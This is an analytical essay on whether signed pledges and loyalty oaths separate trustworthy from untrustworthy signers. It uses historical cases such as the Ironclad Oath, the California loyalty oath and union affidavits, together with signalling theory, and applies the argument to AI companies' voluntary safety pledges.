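# Do Signed Pledges Screen Out Bad Actors? Evidence from Loyalty Oaths, Declarations and AI Safety Pledges

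## What a signed pledge is supposed to reveal

A pledge is a signed statement about the signer's future conduct. Governments, employers and professional bodies often use pledges, along with oaths and declarations about what a person believes or has done, to sort people. Those who sign get the post, the contract or public approval, and those who refuse do not. Economists call this screening, which means sorting people by a trait that nobody can see directly, using a choice that people with the trait make differently from people without it. If both groups make the same choice, it can't be used to tell them apart.

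*A Landholder VII*, published in the Connecticut Courant on 17 December 1787, argued that religious tests for public office failed in this way. The draft United States Constitution forbade such tests for federal posts, although nine states had them in their own constitutions, and the essay answered readers who took the ban for hostility to religion. Its pseudonymous author was "most likely" Oliver Ellsworth, a Connecticut delegate to the convention that drafted the Constitution, according to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution (CSAC) in Wisconsin.

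Ellsworth argued that even the mildest test he could think of, a declaration of belief in God and in the divine authority of scripture, would give no security, because an unprincipled man could make it in public and excuse himself by calling it a formality. The case for the declaration, as he set it out, was that a believer may be less likely to betray his country. His evidence against it came from England, where Parliament under Charles II had made civil and military officers take the sacrament in the Church of England's form within six months of their appointment, on pain of a £500 penalty and loss of the office. Ellsworth reported that the most immoral men took it, and that many clergymen subscribed to the Thirty-nine Articles, the Church's statement of doctrine, while disbelieving several of them. He concluded that "men of loose principles will, by an external compliance, evade" such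 laws, and that anyone the laws do exclude will be a person of principle. Six weeks later the Reverend Daniel Shute made much the same argument to the Massachusetts ratifying convention, in one of the *Daniel Shute and Phillips Payson Speeches*. He said that dishonest men "will not hesitate to subscribe to any thing" that advances them, so a test would shut out only honest men.

Supporters of the tests argued, in CSAC's summary, that an official can hide his misdeeds from the public but not from God, so a believer has a reason to behave that no earthly authority can supply. James Madison had already answered this in a letter of 28 October 1787, *James Madison to Edmund Pendleton*, by pointing out that officials have to swear an oath anyway. If a man believes in God and in punishment for perjury, the oath restrains him without an earlier test, and if he believes in neither, he will sign the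 test as easily as he takes the oath. Madison's point is more modest than Ellsworth's and harder to rebut, since it holds even if no honest person ever refuses to sign.

Ellsworth was writing to win support for ratification, and he offered examples rather than counts. He claimed both that unscrupulous people will sign and that those who refuse are people of principle, and one could be true without the other. The first depends on how easy it is to lie, and lying about a belief is very easy. The second depends on what the refusers object to in the demand. He also said the English laws were ostensibly aimed at Catholics but were really designed to keep Protestant dissenters out of office. If so, the lawmakers may have got what they wanted, because a sincere dissenter was just the sort of person who would refuse the Anglican sacrament. A test can be quite good at finding people who take a conviction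 too seriously to deny it and still be useless for finding people of integrity.

### Four outcomes and two errors

Suppose that the trait wanted is trustworthiness. Each person has it or lacks it, and signs or refuses.

| | Signs | Refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy** | Rightly let in | Honest refuser, wrongly kept out |
| **Not trustworthy** | False signer, wrongly let in | Rightly kept out |

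A false signer is someone who signs although the statement is untrue of them or they do not intend to keep it. An honest refuser has the wanted trait but will not sign, on grounds of conscience, principle or wording. These two errors have different causes. False signers are plentiful when signing falsely brings them little guilt, damage to their reputation or expected punishment. Honest refusal depends on how strongly people who have the trait object to the demand or its wording. Phillips Payson, who spoke on the same day as Shute, is an example of someone with such an objection. As a clergyman, he would presumably have passed most religious tests, yet he called human tribunals for the conscience "impious encroachments" on God's authority.

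Suppose 80 of 100 candidates for a post are trustworthy. All 20 untrustworthy candidates sign, as Ellsworth would expect, and so do 72 of the trustworthy ones, while the other eight refuse on conscience. Of the 92 signers, 78 per cent are trustworthy, slightly less than the 80 per cent of the original pool, and everyone who refused is trustworthy. Now suppose 15 of the 20 untrustworthy candidates refuse to sign because they are unwilling to lie. About 94 per cent of the 77 signers are then trustworthy, so signing is now good evidence of trustworthiness. But eight of the 23 refusers are also trustworthy, so an employer who treats refusal as a confession misjudges about a third of them. A signature is evidence that the signer is trustworthy only when trustworthy people sign at a higher rate than the rest, and even then a refusal may be weak evidence of anything bad.

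### Screening, binding and punishing

People want other things from a pledge besides screening. They may hope that signing itself will change the signer's conduct, through a sense of obligation or fear of embarrassment. This change is called a binding effect. Or they may want grounds to punish a signer who breaks the pledge or turns out to have lied.

During the Civil War, the US Congress wrote all three purposes into one text. The Ironclad Test Oath of July 1862, which the Library of Congress' *Oath of Office* (2015) describes, was meant to screen out rebels by making federal officials swear that they had never voluntarily borne arms against the United States or helped those who did. They also promised to support and defend the Constitution in future, which might bind them. Anyone who swore falsely was guilty of perjury and barred for life from federal office.

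Success at one of these purposes is not evidence of success at another. If every candidate signs and then behaves a little better, the pledge has bound people but screened nobody, because signing doesn't distinguish one candidate from another. If only careful people sign, and they would have been just as careful without signing, the pledge identifies careful people but doesn't change their behavior. The gap between signers and non-signers is then a selection effect, a difference that existed before anyone signed. If signatory companies test their products more thoroughly than non-signatories, that comparison alone doesn't show whether the pledge improved the signatories or the more thorough companies chose to sign.

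A prosecutor can charge a former rebel with perjury only after he has taken the oath, so every conviction is also a case in which the oath failed to screen out a false signer. The threat of prosecution may still deter others from signing. *The Congressional Debate over the Ironclad Oath*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, quotes Treasury Secretary Hugh McCulloch, who complained after the war that he could not find competent revenue officers for the South who could take the oath. McCulloch belonged to an administration that wanted a milder oath and had reason to exaggerate, but his complaint is at odds with the idea that people will sign whether or not they qualify. The number of perjury convictions could not have shown whether the oath deterred liars, since a low number might mean that they had stayed away or that nobody had looked for them.

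### Facts, beliefs and promises

Senator James Bayard of Delaware, who fought the Ironclad oath, objected that it was no longer a "promissory oath" about the present and future but an "expurgatory test oath" about the past. The difference matters for screening because a statement about past conduct is true or false on the day of signing, and someone with access to the records can check it. When the House of Representatives met in December 1865, its Republican majority used the records of the members elected by the former slave states, rather than their consciences, to decide who could swear in good faith, and turned nearly all of them away.

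A statement of belief is true or false when it is signed, but no archive can show which. A promise describes future conduct, so only the signer's intention can be false at that point. Someone may sign sincerely and break the promise two years later, when a rival is gaining ground or money runs short. That does not make them a false signer, though the damage may be the same. Screening has to take place before anyone can check whether the signer keeps the promise.

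A test oath, in the broad sense, is a compelled declaration about belief, membership or past conduct that decides who may hold a position. A reference article from EBSCO limits the term to oaths about the past, which would exclude the religious tests that Ellsworth attacked. The drafters of the Constitution required officials to make a promise but banned one kind of test. According to the National Park Service's *Oaths, Affirmations and Religious Tests*, they were debating an article requiring officials to swear support for the Constitution when they added "or affirmation" after "oath", and Charles Pinckney then moved the ban on religious tests. The added words let people who would not swear, such as Quakers, make the same promise in another form, which eased the conflict with their conscience without giving liars a new way to avoid the promise.

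### Compelled and voluntary signatures

A compelled declaration is a statement that a person or organisation must sign to get or keep a job, licence, contract or benefit. Compulsion gives dishonest people a motive to sign and penalises honest people who refuse. It also tempts the people in charge to treat refusal as an admission. Bayard complained that the Ironclad law took a man's "silence as evidence of guilt". He refused the oath himself, lost a Senate vote by 28 to 11, then swore it and resigned his seat. If he swore truly, the Senate could have learned nothing about his loyalty from his refusal. The same was true of those who refused the University of California's oath in 1950 if, as MTSU, the host of the First Amendment Encyclopedia, says, they were defending academic independence and were not communists. Vague wording can also lead honest people to refuse, because careful signers worry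 about what they are swearing to. In *Cole v. Richardson* (1972), the US Supreme Court set conditions for loyalty oaths, including that people of ordinary intelligence should not have to guess at the meaning.

A voluntary pledge should be better evidence, since nobody loses a livelihood by declining, but few pledges are fully voluntary. Many are elicited promises, which people give because someone asked, and a request from a government or a customer is awkward to turn down. Refusing may also have disadvantages. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is a voluntary code for companies that supply general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie chatbots, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means and may face more requests for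 information, because officials will know less about what they do. That reason is sensible, but it means that a company may sign mainly to save itself paperwork, and it can withdraw its signature at any time. A company can also sign only part of the code, as Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, did when it signed one of the three chapters.

### Pledges by AI developers

A safety pledge is an AI developer's public commitment to test, secure, report on or hold back its models. In May 2024, the UK government announced that 16 companies had promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their most advanced models, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep severe risks below set thresholds. A non-misuse pledge is a developer's commitment not to use its systems, or let others use them, for named harmful ends. These might include helping a small group to seize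 power, the danger that Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes. Outsiders have a motive to treat either kind of signature as a sign of character, because they cannot watch what happens inside a laboratory but can read a list of signatories, and a company that breaks a public promise risks embarrassment. Governments and signatories encourage that reading. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes that the companies that made those commitments in 2023 took on a duty to earn public trust. The accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September 2026 refers to building "trust with customers and the public", as quoted in Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). The Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles and several AI companies presented that December, also "aim to build trust in AI", according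 to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). The European Commission goes further by offering "increased trust" to the individual companies that adhere to its code, and it undertook to presume good faith in signatories that had not carried out every commitment straight after signing. But it says it offers the extra trust because these companies are open about the measures they take, which officials learn from what a company discloses after it has signed.

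## Theory: when signing separates the trustworthy from the rest

Before signatories have disclosed anything, an official can learn something from the list of names only if untrustworthy companies tend not to sign. A simple model of the decision to sign shows when such companies would decline.

Signing brings a benefit, B, such as a job, a contract or public approval. An untrustworthy person who signs suffers a harm from lying, L, made up of guilt, damage to reputation and expected punishment. A trustworthy person who signs is telling the truth and so avoids L, but he may suffer a harm to his conscience, C, if he objects to the demand or its wording. People sign when the benefit is larger than the harm, so the untrustworthy sign if B > L and the trustworthy sign if B > C.

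Both costs differ from person to person. Some liars feel terrible about lying and others feel nothing. Most honest people don't mind a routine form, while a few would sooner lose the job. A pledge can therefore split each group. Let U be the share of untrustworthy people who sign, T the share of trustworthy people who sign, and p the untrustworthy share of everyone who receives the demand. Then:

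untrustworthy share of signers = pU ÷ (pU + (1 − p)T)

The untrustworthy make up a smaller share of signers than of the whole pool (p) only when they refuse to sign at a higher rate than the trustworthy. The odds that a signer is untrustworthy equal the odds for the whole pool multiplied by U/T, where U and T are the shares of the untrustworthy and the trustworthy who sign. If 90 per cent of the untrustworthy sign and 97 per cent of the trustworthy do, the odds fall by only about 7 per cent.

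### A thousand applicants

Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants, of whom 20 are untrustworthy. Of the other 980, 29 (about 3 per cent) refuse to sign on grounds of conscience. The results then depend on how many of the 20 untrustworthy applicants refuse.

| Untrustworthy applicants who refuse | Signers | Untrustworthy share of signers | Refusers | Honest refusers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 971 | 2.1% | 29 | 29 (100%) |
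| 2 | 969 | 1.9% | 31 | 29 (94%) |
| 10 | 961 | 1.0% | 39 | 29 (74%) |
| All 20 | 951 | 0% | 49 | 29 (59%) |

Without a pledge, 2.0 per cent of the applicants are untrustworthy. If 18 of the 20 untrustworthy applicants sign, the share falls only to 1.9 per cent, and the employer has turned away 29 honest people to avoid two dishonest ones. That might be sensible at a plant that handles plutonium, where one bad employee could do enormous harm, but it would not be at a library. If all 20 sign, the pledge makes the pool slightly worse, because it removes only honest people. If checks and penalties persuade ten of them to refuse, the untrustworthy share halves, and the employer loses about three honest applicants for each dishonest one he avoids.

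Refusal is some evidence of untrustworthiness unless all 20 untrustworthy applicants sign. If two of the 31 refusers are untrustworthy, for instance, their share is 6.5 per cent, more than three times the share in the pool. But no penalty for lying, however harsh, can make most refusers untrustworthy, because even if the pledge worked perfectly and all 20 refused, the 29 honest refusers would outnumber them.

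Better wording can make a refusal more informative. Suppose ten untrustworthy applicants refuse to sign, and a redraft satisfies 25 of the 29 trustworthy objectors. The untrustworthy share of signers stays at 1.0 per cent, so the value of a signature as evidence barely changes. But refusals fall from 39 to 14, and ten of those 14 come from untrustworthy applicants, so a refusal goes from weak to fairly strong evidence of untrustworthiness.

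### Benefits, penalties and wording

Raising the benefit leads more people of both kinds to sign. If the post is valuable enough, nearly everyone signs, U and T both approach 100 per cent, and the signatures give almost no information about who is trustworthy. This is a problem for anyone who relies on pledges, because people most want to screen candidates for the posts that are most worth lying to get.

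The expected punishment for lying is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty. Suppose a job is worth 100 to a dishonest applicant, the guilt of lying would take away 20 of that, and he faces a 10 per cent chance of a penalty of 500. His guilt and expected punishment add up to 20 + 50 = 70, which is less than the job is worth, so he signs. If the chance of detection doubles, the total rises to 120 and he refuses. If the job's value then rises to 150, he signs again. The penalty has to exist outside the text of the pledge, and penalties for false statements work mainly where someone can check the statement against a record.

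Penalties can also deter honest people. If the wording is so vague that a truthful signer thinks he has a 5 per cent chance of being wrongly convicted, the same penalty adds 25 to his expected loss from signing. Penalties therefore screen best when the statement is precise.

### Spence and the cost of a signal

The condition that U must be smaller than T resembles one from the economics of education. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered employers who can't see how productive applicants are and look at their schooling instead. He argued that employers can't use schooling to tell applicants apart unless it is less burdensome for the productive ones. If it is equally burdensome for everyone, all applicants facing the same wages will choose the same amount of schooling.

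In his example, members of one group are worth 1 to the employer, and each unit of schooling costs them the equivalent of 1 in money, time and effort. Members of the other group are worth 2, and schooling costs them half as much. The employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone who reaches a set level of schooling, y*, and 1 to everyone else. Reaching y* therefore raises an applicant's wage by 1. It costs the less productive applicants y*, so they won't get the schooling if y* is above 1. It costs the more productive ones y*/2, so they will get it if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the groups perfectly, so raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 increases the productive group's costs without improving the sorting. Similarly, if an oath already deters every liar, making it sterner only adds to the burden on honest signers.

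A signature that burdens nobody is like a schooling requirement of zero, which everyone meets. But Spence counted psychic costs along with money, so a signature that takes two seconds can still be a signal if lying is painful enough to the people the employer wants to exclude. He also pointed out that the cost of a signal can fall with one kind of ability and not with another. This seriously limits pledges, because the people who find a false signature painful are those who dislike lying, and they may or may not be careful, competent or loyal. A promise to be careful will therefore help a laboratory find careful staff only to the extent that careless people are also reluctant to lie.

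A difference in costs isn't enough to separate the groups either. If people could get only one or three units of schooling, Spence showed, one unit would be too little to distinguish the productive group, and three would cost its members more than the extra wage. Signatures also come in fixed amounts, since a person either signs a given text or doesn't. There may be no text that deters liars but is mild enough for honest people to sign.

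Spence also found that a requirement can persist even when it gives the employer no information. Suppose the two groups are of equal size, and the employer believes that anyone below the required level belongs to the less productive one. He pays 1 to people below that level and the average, 1.5, to people who reach it. Everyone will reach it if doing so costs less than 0.5, so nobody falls below the required level and proves him wrong. Compelled declarations are prone to the same problem. An employer who takes refusal as proof of guilt penalizes it so heavily that almost everyone signs. If a few people refuse and he turns them away, he never finds out how they would have behaved in the job, so he has no reason to revise his opinion of them.

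In Spence's model, job seekers look for work too seldom to build a reputation for sending truthful signals, and the cost of the signal takes the place of reputation. A large company that signs pledges repeatedly has more to lose by signing falsely if outsiders can find out, because a reputation for false signatures would hurt it.

### When words are free

If lying has no direct consequences for the signer, a signature is what game theorists call cheap talk, a message that affects people only through how its audience responds. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such messages can still be useful. They imagine a company, Rayco, that has a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill, and an applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. If Sally is able, the demanding job is worth 2 to her and the undemanding one, which would bore her, is worth 0. If she is less able, the demanding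 job is worth 0 because of the stress, and the undemanding one is worth 1. She has no reason to lie about her ability, because being put in the wrong job would hurt her as well as Rayco.

In a second version of the example, only one number changes. The demanding job now pays better and nobody can monitor it closely, so it is worth 2 to Sally even if she is less able. She will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim. The same is usually true of a free pledge of good character, because an honest cashier and a thief both want the shop to think they are honest.

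*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the case between these extremes, where the speaker wants to exaggerate but only up to a point. In its model, the speaker reports only a range that contains the truth, and under certain assumptions the reports become more informative as the two sides' preferences become more alike.

Suppose, for illustration, that firms score between 0 and 100 for carefulness, every score is equally likely, and each firm wants an official to think it 10 points more careful than it is. The official wants an accurate estimate. If firms could name exact scores, they would inflate them, the official would discount the claims, and firms would inflate them further. But suppose each firm can only call itself "careful" or "less careful". One stable outcome is that firms below 30 choose "less careful" and the rest choose "careful". The official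 then estimates the less careful firms at 15, the middle of their range, and the careful ones at 65. A firm with a true score of 25 wants to be rated 35, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it calls itself less careful. The more firms want to exaggerate, the lower the dividing line falls. If they want to seem 25 points more careful than they are, the line reaches zero and every firm calls itself careful.

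A pledge also allows only two answers, so it might sort people even if lying itself had no downside, provided the untrustworthy had something to lose by looking too good, as people do in some markets. *Sorting through Cheap Talk* presents a model and an experiment in a large online labour market, where employers could state how willing they were to pay for more experienced workers. Making these statements was free, and job-seekers could use them to decide where to apply and how much pay to ask for. In the model, the statements are informative under certain conditions, because an employer who exaggerates may attract workers who ask for more than he wants to pay. A safety pledge would sort companies in the same way if signing brought inspections that a careless company could not bear, but not if it brought only praise.

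Most real signatures fall between free talk and a statement that nobody can falsify, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats those two cases as the ends of a continuum. A small cost of lying may help little. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, studied people who can send both free messages and messages that are costly to falsify, and found that as the cost shrinks, the model comes arbitrarily close to one with cheap talk alone. An employer who adds a solemn heading to a form but never checks the answers shouldn't expect much from it. But Farrell and Rabin concede that people don't seem to lie as much as game theory suggests they should, which is a reason to think that guilt deters many of them from lying. Experiments are needed to measure how strong this effect is and whether a promise adds to it.

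### Dishonesty and conviction

The theory predicts opposite results depending on which trait the employer is trying to keep out. If the trait is dishonesty, the people who have it are also those who mind lying least. A habitual embezzler can promise not to steal without any discomfort, and he has a stronger reason than most to want the job. Nearly all 20 untrustworthy applicants then sign, so U is close to 100 per cent.

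If the unwanted trait is a strong conviction, the people an employer wants to exclude may be the ones who find it hardest to sign. Suppose the 20 unwanted applicants are members of a sect, rather than thieves, and their faith forbids them to deny it. If 18 of them refuse to sign a statement that they don't belong, two remain among the 953 signers, or 0.2 per cent. The statement screens out members of the sect very well, though 29 of the 47 refusers are still people who object for some other reason. It also excludes the more honest members of the sect, since the two who signed were prepared to lie about their faith.

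A strong conviction deters someone from signing a pledge falsely only if it makes that particular false statement painful. A secret agent may believe fervently in his cause, but if it permits him to deceive its enemies, he will sign without hesitation. An AI company that sincerely thinks it wrong to withhold any model from the public might well refuse a pledge to hold back dangerous ones, and its refusal would be informative, whereas a company with no views beyond what investors like to hear would sign.

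### Strict churches

The best evidence that demands can screen people comes from institutions that ask for much more than a signature. *Why Strict Churches Thrive* (2014) describes churches that expect members to give 15 to 20 hours a week, limit whom members befriend or marry, forbid coffee or beer, and rule out some secular entertainment. It is puzzling that anyone joins these churches when easier ones are available.

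A church's members produce much of what it offers. A congregation is more rewarding when the others turn up, sing and help, but someone who contributes little still enjoys the result, and too many such people lower the average contribution. The economist Laurence Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and stigma*, modelled religion as a club of this kind and showed that rational members may benefit from self-sacrifice, stigma and bizarre restrictions. These demands drive away the half-committed, and those who stay get a better church. He also applied the model to communes, fraternities, political parties and work groups.

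This fits Spence's condition, because giving up Saturday night is a smaller sacrifice for someone who would rather be at church. The demand also has an advantage over a pledge, because members must meet it every week in front of each other. Even someone who fakes commitment for 20 hours a week gives the church the participation it is screening for, and the church can observe that participation directly. An employer cannot similarly observe whether a clerk will resist a bribe in three years' time.

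Strict rules can exclude people the group would want. A devout single mother with two jobs can't spare 20 hours, so the church loses her, just as an employer loses an honest person who refuses to sign. Some of the extra participation may also be a binding effect of the rules rather than a result of screening, because members who may not befriend outsiders or go to their parties have fewer other things to do. Still, Iannaccone's argument shows that a burdensome demand can serve a purpose. It suggests that the burden should resemble the conduct the organisation wants. Requiring a company to complete an expensive outside audit before signing would be closer to the church's demands than asking it to sign a promise to be careful.

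### Distasteful professions of loyalty

Crabtree, Kern and Siegel (2020), in *Cults of personality, preference falsification, and the dictator's dilemma*, argue that a dictator can learn something useful even from his subordinates' extravagant praise, which consists only of words. Repeating absurdities is psychologically hard, but less so for people who are loyal to the regime or unscrupulous. In their model, watching who joins in improves the dictator's choice of personnel under a wide variety of circumstances, and it helps most when he values the same traits that make joining in easy.

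In *Unscrupulous Flattery* (2020), the political scientist Xavier Marquez explains why he once thought flattery couldn't show a dictator who was loyal. If the rewards or punishments are large enough, opportunists flatter as eagerly as true believers, and the dictator can't tell them apart. Crabtree and his co-authors reply, in effect, that he may not need to, because a regime that tortures people and seizes their property has work for those who will do anything, and someone willing to repeat barefaced lies is a promising recruit.

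Suppose a ruler has 100 officials, of whom 20 are loyal, 30 are unscrupulous opportunists and 50 are neither. He demands praise so ridiculous that the 50 refuse and leave. Among those who remain, the loyal share rises from 20 to 40 per cent and the unscrupulous share from 30 to 60 per cent. This may suit a secret police force, but it would be disastrous for a bank, a hospital or an AI laboratory looking for trustworthy people, because it drives away every scrupulous person who is not already devoted to the employer. The argument for demanding distasteful declarations therefore holds when the person demanding them wants devotion or a lack of scruple, and it counts against using them to find integrity.

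The historical evidence for this theory is mixed even for dictators. Marquez thinks it fits Lazar Kaganovich, who coined the word "Stalinism", falsified votes for Stalin in 1934 and seems to have been in genuine awe of him. But Stalin did not need flattery to learn which associates were ruthless, since he had seen them at work. Marquez notes that in China the leading promoters of the Mao cult were not obviously more loyal than others, and that Mao remained suspicious of them. He suspects that in both countries the cult did more to stop rivals from uniting against the leader than to reveal anyone's character to him.

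### What pressure conceals

The economist Timur Kuran's account of public opinion gives reasons to expect that what people profess under pressure will hide more of their views than it shows. He defines preference falsification as expressing a preference "that differs from one's private preference" (his book, quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*). According to Rasmusen's (1998) review of the book, people in Kuran's theory weigh intrinsic utility from the outcome itself, reputational utility from others' reactions, and expressive utility from speaking their minds.

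One signature among thousands rarely changes an outcome, so people deciding whether to sign a public declaration mostly weigh reputation against self-expression. In the signing model, the gain in reputation is part of B, the benefit of signing, and the loss of self-expression is part of the conscience cost or the lying cost. Each new signature can also make the remaining refusers more conspicuous, which raises B for the next person. People with very different private opinions may all end up signing, and the list will then greatly overstate support for the declaration. Rasmusen objected that Kuran largely takes the three utilities (from the outcome, reputation and self-expression) for granted, and he called expressive utility "problematic". The objection also applies to conscience costs, since the model can't be used to predict who will refuse without an independent idea of how much people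 mind signing.

This leaves a ruler short of information. Wintrobe (2012), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, observed that a dictator cannot use threats or even enormous rewards to find out whether the population really worships him. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, re-examine Wintrobe's claim that repression makes an autocrat less secure because he knows less about discontent.

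These accounts conflict with that of Crabtree and his co-authors less than they seem to, because they apply to different demands and different people. When a whole town must applaud, clapping is easy and refusing is dangerous, so B exceeds almost everyone's costs. Almost everyone claps, and Kuran is right that observers learn little. Crabtree and his co-authors confine their model to elites, whose behaviour the dictator sees for himself and whom he might appoint to a post. Flattery in their model requires acts embarrassing enough that some people refuse. They also find that the sorting doesn't last, because the dictator must demand increasingly extreme acts as the old ones become normal.

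Once everyone signs the standard pledge, an employer looking for honest people can't screen out liars by writing a new one with more sweeping promises and more solemn language. A practised liar would find the new pledge no harder to sign than the old one, while conscientious people, who read what they sign and worry about whether they can live up to it, would find it much harder.

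## Loyalty oaths in history: who signed and who refused

Conscientious employees at the University of California read the loyalty oath they were asked to sign in 1949, and the dispute that followed left an unusually full record of who refused and why. University employees already swore to support the federal and state constitutions. In March 1949 the university's president, Robert Sproul, asked its governing board, the Regents, to add an oath about subversion, and they approved it unanimously after little discussion. According to the Free Speech Movement Archives' *The Loyalty Oath at the University of California*, Sproul was apparently trying to forestall Jack Tenney, a state senator who wanted the legislature to control loyalty matters at the university.

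The Regents changed the wording twice. The first text, which the faculty didn't see until June, required signers to swear that they did not believe in, belong to or support any organisation that advocated overthrowing the government by illegal means. Professors complained, partly because they found this ambiguous, and within two weeks the Regents replaced it with a denial of Communist Party membership and of any commitment that conflicted with the oath. In April 1950 they wrote a similar denial into the annual employment contract as a condition of pay.

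The second version should have been easier for a careful person to sign, because people generally know whether they belong to a party. *Panofsky agonistes* (Jackson, 2009) reports that half the faculty had signed by August 1949. But after eight months 13.5 per cent still hadn't, according to Time, and the Regents told them to sign or leave. By then the refusers objected mainly to the demand itself, so rewording the oath couldn't satisfy them. They held that a political test for employment violated academic freedom, and that a yearly contract containing one would end tenure. Charles Muscatine, an assistant professor of English, had been telling his first-year students to stick by their convictions, and the Daily Bruin (2005) quotes him as saying he didn't see how he could face them if he signed.

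Most of the faculty did not object to the purpose of the oath. In a secret ballot in March 1950, 79 per cent voted for a policy of keeping Communists off the faculty. Some may have voted tactically, since their leaders had assured them that the Regents would accept the vote in place of individual oaths. But nobody could lose a job over a secret vote, so the ballot is better evidence of what professors thought than their signatures are.

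Faculty committees then interviewed refusers who asked for a hearing. In the north of the state, 52 people appeared, and the committee recommended keeping 47 of them. It withheld its recommendation from the other five because they would not cooperate, but changed its mind in October. The southern committee examined 27 people and found all but one to be "loyal citizens". The hearings produced no evidence that the refusers were the people the Regents wanted to exclude, although a secret Communist could have lied to a committee as easily as on a form, and the southern committee paid little attention to party membership.

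The Regents overruled the committees by 12 votes to 10. By then, about half of the 62 holdouts the committees had cleared had signed. On 25 August 1950 the Regents dismissed the rest, 31 people by the usual count, without accusing any of them of being a Communist. The committees had cleared both groups, so loyalty does not explain why some signed and others refused. That presumably depended on how strongly they objected and how well they could bear losing their jobs.

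This evidence doesn't cover the 157 employees the Regents had also dismissed in June, who had neither signed nor asked for a hearing. The Free Speech Movement Archives describe most of them as staff leaving in disgust, but no committee interviewed them, and a Communist who wanted to avoid both perjury and questions would have left the same way. If 16 of the 157 were Communists, which is only a guess, then so were roughly one in 15 of all those who refused that summer. That would be a far higher rate than anyone suspected among the staff as a whole, though the great majority of refusers would still not have been Communists.

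### What the Regents learned from signatures

Much less is known about the politics of people who signed. Irving David Fox, a 28-year-old physicist and teaching assistant at Berkeley, signed the oath and denied being a member of the Communist Party. The Regents still dismissed him in December 1949, after he had appeared before the House Un-American Activities Committee, which investigated alleged Communists. The Oakland Tribune (1950) reported that Fox told a protest meeting that the Regents had given him a single hearing and asked only about his answers to the congressional investigators. He also said that he had given up his earlier beliefs two or three years before the university hired him. Nobody proved that he had signed falsely. Signing did not protect him if he was truthful, and if the Regents were right to distrust him, they learned this from his testimony rather than from the oath.

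The university lost many people whose loyalty was not in doubt because of the oath. Another 37 professors resigned in protest, 47 scholars turned down appointments, and the university dropped 55 courses. The Harvard Crimson reported a faculty committee's estimate that California had lost at least 110 professors. That estimate seems to include the 47 scholars who never worked there, since the Free Speech Movement Archives put the final number of dismissals at 26, and 26, 37 and 47 add up to 110. Harold Winkler, one of those dismissed, said the figure left out nearly a hundred teaching fellows, instructors and lecturers.

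The university also lost people who had signed. Wolfgang Panofsky, a young physicist who had helped develop instruments for measuring the Hiroshima and Nagasaki explosions, signed the oath and turned down offers from Columbia and Harvard because he wanted to continue his experiments. He decided to resign after the Regents dismissed the 157, so his signature was not a reliable sign that he was content. His department lost six members over the oath, including all four of its theorists. Two of the six had resigned rather than sign, and the Regents had fired two more.

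The university also ran the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, where employees had to sign the same oath. A physicist who arrived there in June 1950 recalled, in a letter published in Physics Today under the title *Berkeley loyalty oath tested politics, fear—not loyalty* (2009), that only about two of some 3,000 staff declined. After almost sixty years his or her memory may be off by a few people, but the rate would still be far below 13.5 per cent. The professors probably refused more often because they had tenure and a tradition of governing themselves, both of which they thought the oath threatened, and not because they were two hundred times as likely as bomb designers to be subversive.

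In October 1952 the California Supreme Court ordered the university to take the refusers back, because the legislature had already settled the question of loyalty oaths and the Regents had no power to add their own. The legislature's Levering Act required all state employees to disclose past membership in subversive organisations, and the court upheld that oath on the same day. The Levering oath lasted until December 1967, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *University of California Regents Adopt Loyalty Oath*.

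California kept a milder oath, which has excluded people whom no one suspects of wrongdoing. State employees must swear, without mental reservation, to "support and defend" the constitutions "against all enemies, foreign and domestic." FIRE's *Marjorie Heins on 'The Insidious Persistence of Loyalty Oaths'* describes how Wendy Gonaver, a Quaker, lost a lectureship at California State University, Fullerton, because she thought these words conflicted with her pacifism and wouldn't sign. A less scrupulous pacifist could have treated the words as a formality. The drafters presumably added the clause about mental reservation to stop evasion, but it makes the oath harder for someone like Gonaver to sign, because it rules out the private qualification that might have let her do so.

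### Union leaders and the non-Communist affidavit

The California hearings dealt only with refusers, so they could not show what actual Communists did when faced with such a form, but there is some evidence from trade unions. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, every union officer had to file a yearly affidavit saying that he was not a member of the Communist Party or affiliated with it, and did not believe in overthrowing the government by force. If any officer failed to file, the union lost access to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that runs elections for union representation and hears complaints against employers. According to Justia's summary of the Supreme Court's 1950 decision upholding the requirement, Congress was worried about "political strikes", which Communist officials called to serve the party or a foreign government.

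Several of the best-known refusers were anti-Communists. John L. Lewis, the miners' leader and a vice-president of the American Federation of Labor, would not sign. The federation voted to abolish its vice-presidencies so that it could comply without him, and the former vice-presidents kept their seats on its executive board. The United Steelworkers of America also held out. Its *Supplemental Statement for the Petitioners* told the Supreme Court that the union's officers "are not Communists and have never been" and that its constitution barred Communists. The union could have complied at any time, but it filed its affidavits only after submitting its main brief in the case, and two of its local branches had still not filed. While the union held out, anyone who took refusal as a sign of Communism would have been wrong about one of the largest unions in the country.

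Union officers who had been close to the Communist Party often found a way to sign, and Greenwald (1952) describes how in *Non-Communist Affidavits*. The affidavit covered membership on the day of signing, so an officer could resign from the party and truthfully deny being a member later the same day. One did so in 1949 and announced publicly that he still held Communist doctrines and had a right to advocate them. The Labor Board accepted such affidavits over the protest of one of its members, who complained of the union officer's "effrontery". Some unions gave an officer a new title while he went on doing the same job, until the Board closed that loophole. Others let individual members, who didn't have to file affidavits, bring cases to the Board on the union's behalf.

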